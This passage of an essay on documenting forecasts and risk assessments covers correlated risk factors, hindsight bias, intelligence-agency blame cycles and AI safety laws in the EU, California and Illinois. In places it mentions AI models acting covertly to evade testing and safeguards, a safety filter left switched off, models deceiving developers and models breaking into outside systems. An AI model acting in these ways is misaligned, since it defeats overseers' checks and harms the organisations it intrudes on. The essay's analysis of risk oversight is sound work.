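Anthropic then argues that particular terms are low or very low. thezvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The criticism is fair, though writing the terms down shows which guesses matter most.

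The formula can also mislead people if they estimate the factors separately. Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. If it is right, there is a 1% chance of dangerous misalignment and a 5% chance that safeguards would fail to stop a resulting catastrophe. If it is wrong, these chances rise to 20% and 80%, because a covert model is harder to detect in testing and harder to stop later. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.80, or about 1.6%.

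Now suppose that one expert correctly estimates the average chance of misalignment at 2.9%, and another correctly estimates the average chance that safeguards fail at 12.5%. Multiplying these gives about 0.36%, which is less than a quarter of the true figure because the worst cases for one factor are also the worst cases for the other. To avoid this error, assessors should estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail against a misaligned model, not a typical one.

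Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was a simple attempt to use expert judgement in a risk assessment. A more careful version could ask a larger group for percentages, using a Delphi panel or the IDEA protocol. This would preserve the difference between 45% and 0.1%, which was lost in Anthropic's survey, though it would not make estimates of rare catastrophes accurate.

Some of the numbers could also be checked quite soon. When Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological filters, it wrote that it now thought similar undiscovered problems were more likely. It could have added a forecast, such as a 30% chance that before its next risk report it would find another safeguard that had been switched off for at least a month. One such forecast would prove little, but twenty, scored in public, would give readers some idea of how far to trust the company when it calls a risk very low.

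## What does documentation provide apart from accuracy, and at what cost?

An organisation might want to keep written reasons for forecasts even if writing them down never made a forecast more accurate. Most of their other uses come after the outcome is known, or when somebody has to decide what to do about a forecast.

### When the unlikely bill passes

Suppose the bill from the first example becomes law in December, although both forecasters gave it only a 20% chance. Both get the same poor Brier score of 0.64. The one who gave only a number learns almost nothing from this. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so she may have made a mistake or just been unlucky.

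The other forecaster had written that 15 of 50 similar bills passed in time, and that she was taking ten points, or a third, off that 30% because the committee chair would hold no hearing before November. She checks and finds that the chair held none, but the bill passed anyway because party leaders added its text to a spending bill, which needed no hearing. She was right about the hearing but wrong about how much its absence would lower the bill's chances. She goes back to the 15 bills and finds that nine of them passed in the same way. A delay in committee could have hurt only the other six, so she should have taken the same third off their 12%, leaving 8%, and nothing off the nine bills' 18%, for a forecast of 26%.

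Others can check this correction because the 50 bills are in the legislature's records, and she can use it on the next bill. It also shows that little of the surprise was her fault, since at 26% she would still have expected the bill to fail, and on similar bills the correction improves her expected score by only 0.0036.

Dated records also protect people from hindsight. Tetlock and Mellers's *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* points out that people who learn of an event often exaggerate how well they predicted it. People also tend to judge decision makers by their results, however carefully they decided. A dated forecast of 20%, even without a rationale, is enough to stop the forecaster from later remembering it as 40%. A written rationale also stops her from falsely remembering that she had always suspected the party leaders.

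Documentation won't stop other people from judging her unfairly, since anyone who knows about the spending bill will wonder how she could have missed it. According to Tetlock and Mellers, asking people to explain how the opposite could have happened reduces hindsight bias, and an inquiry could try this.

In a post-mortem, reviewers can test only the reasons that somebody wrote down. If something else influenced the forecast, the forecaster will correct the written reasons but continue to be influenced by it in later forecasts.

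### Blame, objections and action

Documentation can help establish who was responsible for a mistake. Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes that a filter covers all the traffic to a model, a manager approves the release on that basis, and the filter turns out to miss some. The record shows who made the false claim, and may show whether the manager asked how the engineer knew. Without a record, each can blame the other. Published records also help outsiders identify what went wrong. Readers in August could see which premise had failed because Anthropic's February risk report had listed its biological filters as a protection.

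People outside an organisation can also object before anything goes wrong, even if they aren't good forecasters. A parliamentary clerk who knows how often leaders bypass committees could have corrected the forecast about the bill without having a view on whether it would pass.

People can also use a rationale to decide what to do. The documented forecast would have risen from 20% to 35% if the chair had changed her mind. If a charity values the bill at £10 million, persuading her is worth up to £1.5 million to it. From the 20% alone, the charity couldn't tell whom to approach. If the charity persuades her and the bill passes, the original forecast will score badly, partly because the charity acted on its rationale.

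### Do decision makers want reasons?

Some observers doubt that decision makers will use forecasts that give only a number. *The Economist*, writing about the British government's forecasting platform, the Cosmic Bazaar, argued that forecasting's long-term future depends on explainability as well as accuracy. A paper in *Intelligence and National Security* concluded that the most fundamental problem was that decision makers had little interest in probability estimates. Adding reasons might lead such people to read the forecast, but they might read the reasons and ignore the number.

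Research on advice and the experiment with audit committees provide better evidence that giving reasons makes people in general more willing to accept a judgement. But it is doubtful that this extra trust goes to the more accurate forecasts. When forecasters rated each other's rationales, their ratings followed length much more closely than accuracy, even though they had no stake in the answer. Politicians often do have a stake and may well do worse, since a long rationale gives them more to quote or attack. Tetlock and Mellers note that partisans accept welcome evidence if they can and unwelcome evidence only if they must.

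A trial with real officials could test whether rationales help them decide which forecasters to trust or only make forecasts more persuasive. Researchers would give officials forecasts from people with good and bad records, adding the rationales for a random half. The rationales would be helping if they led officials to rely more on the good forecasters and less on the bad ones, but only persuading if they led officials to rely more on every forecast. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

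### Blame cycles in intelligence agencies

Tetlock and Mellers wrote about intelligence agencies whose critics judge them one failure at a time. Critics blamed US intelligence for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 2001, and then for inferring too much from the evidence on Iraqi weapons. An agency can satisfy its latest critics just by changing how readily it raises the alarm.

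Suppose an agency watches 100 countries, and ten of them will have a coup this year. If it warns readily, it catches eight of the coups and raises 20 false alarms. People complain about the false alarms, so it demands stronger evidence, and the next year it catches five out of ten coups with five false alarms. Critics then ask how it missed the other five. The agency was about equally good in both years at telling which countries would have a coup, and it could alternate between strict and lenient standards for decades. Catching eight coups with only ten false alarms would be a real improvement, but critics who look at one coup at a time might never notice it.

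Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". They expect it to lead agencies to set up departments that symbolise a commitment to good analysis but accomplish little else, and to make their own records harder to check. A documentation requirement could easily serve the same symbolic purpose and accomplish as little.

Their remedy is to have analysts give probabilities for clearly defined events, score them, and use the scores to find out which of the agency's procedures work. US agencies already had managers rate analysts on how well they followed the official standards. If the standards lead to good judgement, analysts with higher ratings should make more accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers thought that the agencies might have the world's largest collection of data for testing this. The test might also reveal that managers simply gave higher ratings to analysts they agreed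 with. (When Chang and colleagues scored forecasters on their process in a tournament, the result was not flattering to the process score.)

Tetlock and Mellers also want the two sides in a policy dispute to write down in advance what would change their minds. In their example, officials who are 90% sure that China's intentions are benign might agree to drop to 75% if its navy became more aggressive than they expected. That changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so they accept that such aggression is three times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. Without a written commitment, they could explain the aggression away afterwards.

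One official objection was that probabilities don't apply to the unique events that intelligence deals with. Tetlock and Mellers concede that no single forecast between 0% and 100% can be proved wrong, but point out that analysts' calibration can be checked across hundreds of forecasts. The Canadian study of 1,514 forecasts has since shown that such checks are practical.

The incentives are a bigger obstacle. The first agency to publish its mistakes might lose influence instead of gaining trust, especially if a prediction market turned out to be more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers accept this and say that reform needs leaders willing to risk their reputations, which is more of a hope than a solution. They also admit that nobody knows how much the blame cycle reduces accuracy.

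### What the rules require AI developers to write

AI developers now face documentation rules of their own, and it matters whether each rule requires anyone to compare old assessments with what happened.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the most demanding requirements on paper. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as the forecaster noted what would happen if the committee chair changed her mind. The developer must update the report and log the changes if one of those conditions occurs or anything else, such as a serious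 incident or a near miss, materially undermines the justification. After a serious incident, it must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

Developers who sign the code must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so somebody could score it later, but the code doesn't require anyone to do so.

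The code comes closest to requiring a comparison in its rule that safety margins must allow for uncertainty in the assessments. It gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what might matter. A developer that had never measured this accuracy could probably still comply. But it would have much of the material needed to do so, because signatories must keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release.

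California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Before releasing a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Developers send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis. None of these duties involves checking an earlier assessment against what later happened.

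The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. So neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside auditor to compare assessments with outcomes.

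The Illinois auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer's risk judgements were accurate. The audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A developer could follow its published framework, misjudge the risks and still get a clean report. A false statement about catastrophic risk doesn't break the law either, if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This is close to pure process accountability. Protecting honest mistakes is sensible, because companies would otherwise write as little as possible, but the law doesn't require anyone to count how many of these statements turn out to be wrong.

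The definition of an incident would also make counting harder. In Illinois, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, but nobody has reported that the break-ins involved any of these, so similar incidents would probably not count. They would be more likely to count under the EU code, which requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Illinois must also combine and anonymise the information in its yearly incident report, so readers may be unable to match an incident with the assessment that failed to predict it.

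### What it costs

A forecaster with 40 hours can answer 40 questions at an hour each. If she spends another hour writing a full rationale for each, she can answer only 20. Similarly, one industry submission on a draft of the EU code argued that six-monthly reports on how well companies were following their frameworks would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents.

The usual reply is to document only the judgements that matter. A forecaster can write full rationales for the few questions on which somebody will act, and give only numbers for the rest. The final EU code makes similar exceptions. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but not if nothing relevant about the model has changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. The experts who led the drafting also assumed that these rules would apply to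 only about 5 to 15 companies. Still, time spent on paperwork is a loss if the engineers would otherwise have been testing the model.

Documentation can also make people write defensively. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies facing unpredictable blame will sensibly produce estimates that nobody can prove wrong. In a typical estimate they invent, North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but might also shift sharply towards either confrontation or conciliation, so the estimate's author could claim to have been right after almost any outcome. The EU code also permits vague estimates, since it lets developers describe a risk as simply "moderate".

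Asking for probabilities solves much of this problem. It works best when people don't expect punishment for an honest mistake. Illinois protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, and under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But a nervous forecaster can still avoid committing herself by putting every probability near 50%, and only scoring her over many questions will reveal this.

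Documentation can also reveal secrets. After 2001, US agencies shared more documents so that analysts could connect evidence held in different places. Tetlock and Mellers describe how this allowed one soldier at a remote outpost to copy thousands of confidential documents from a shared network and pass them to WikiLeaks. A detailed account of how an AI model might help someone make a weapon, or of which safeguards are weakest, could also be dangerous if it leaked.

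The usual way to protect secrets is to give different readers different versions. The EU's AI Office receives the full report unless national security laws require redactions, while the public gets at most a summary. In Illinois, a developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. If the developer redacts something from a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This protects most secrets but loses some useful outside criticism, because experts such as biologists can't correct errors in passages they aren't shown.

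Documentation can reassure people without good reason, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The Nimrod's safety case took years of work and declared an unsafe aircraft safe. A favourable audit in Illinois could have a similar effect if people read "substantially complied" as "safe". Supporters of documentation can fairly reply that companies would call their models safe anyway, and that a written argument at least gives critics a chance to find the mistake. But a long report probably also convinces more people than a press release would, whether or not it is right. Companies could partly remedy this with little effort by listing, on the first page of each risk report, the claims in the previous one that turned out to be wrong.
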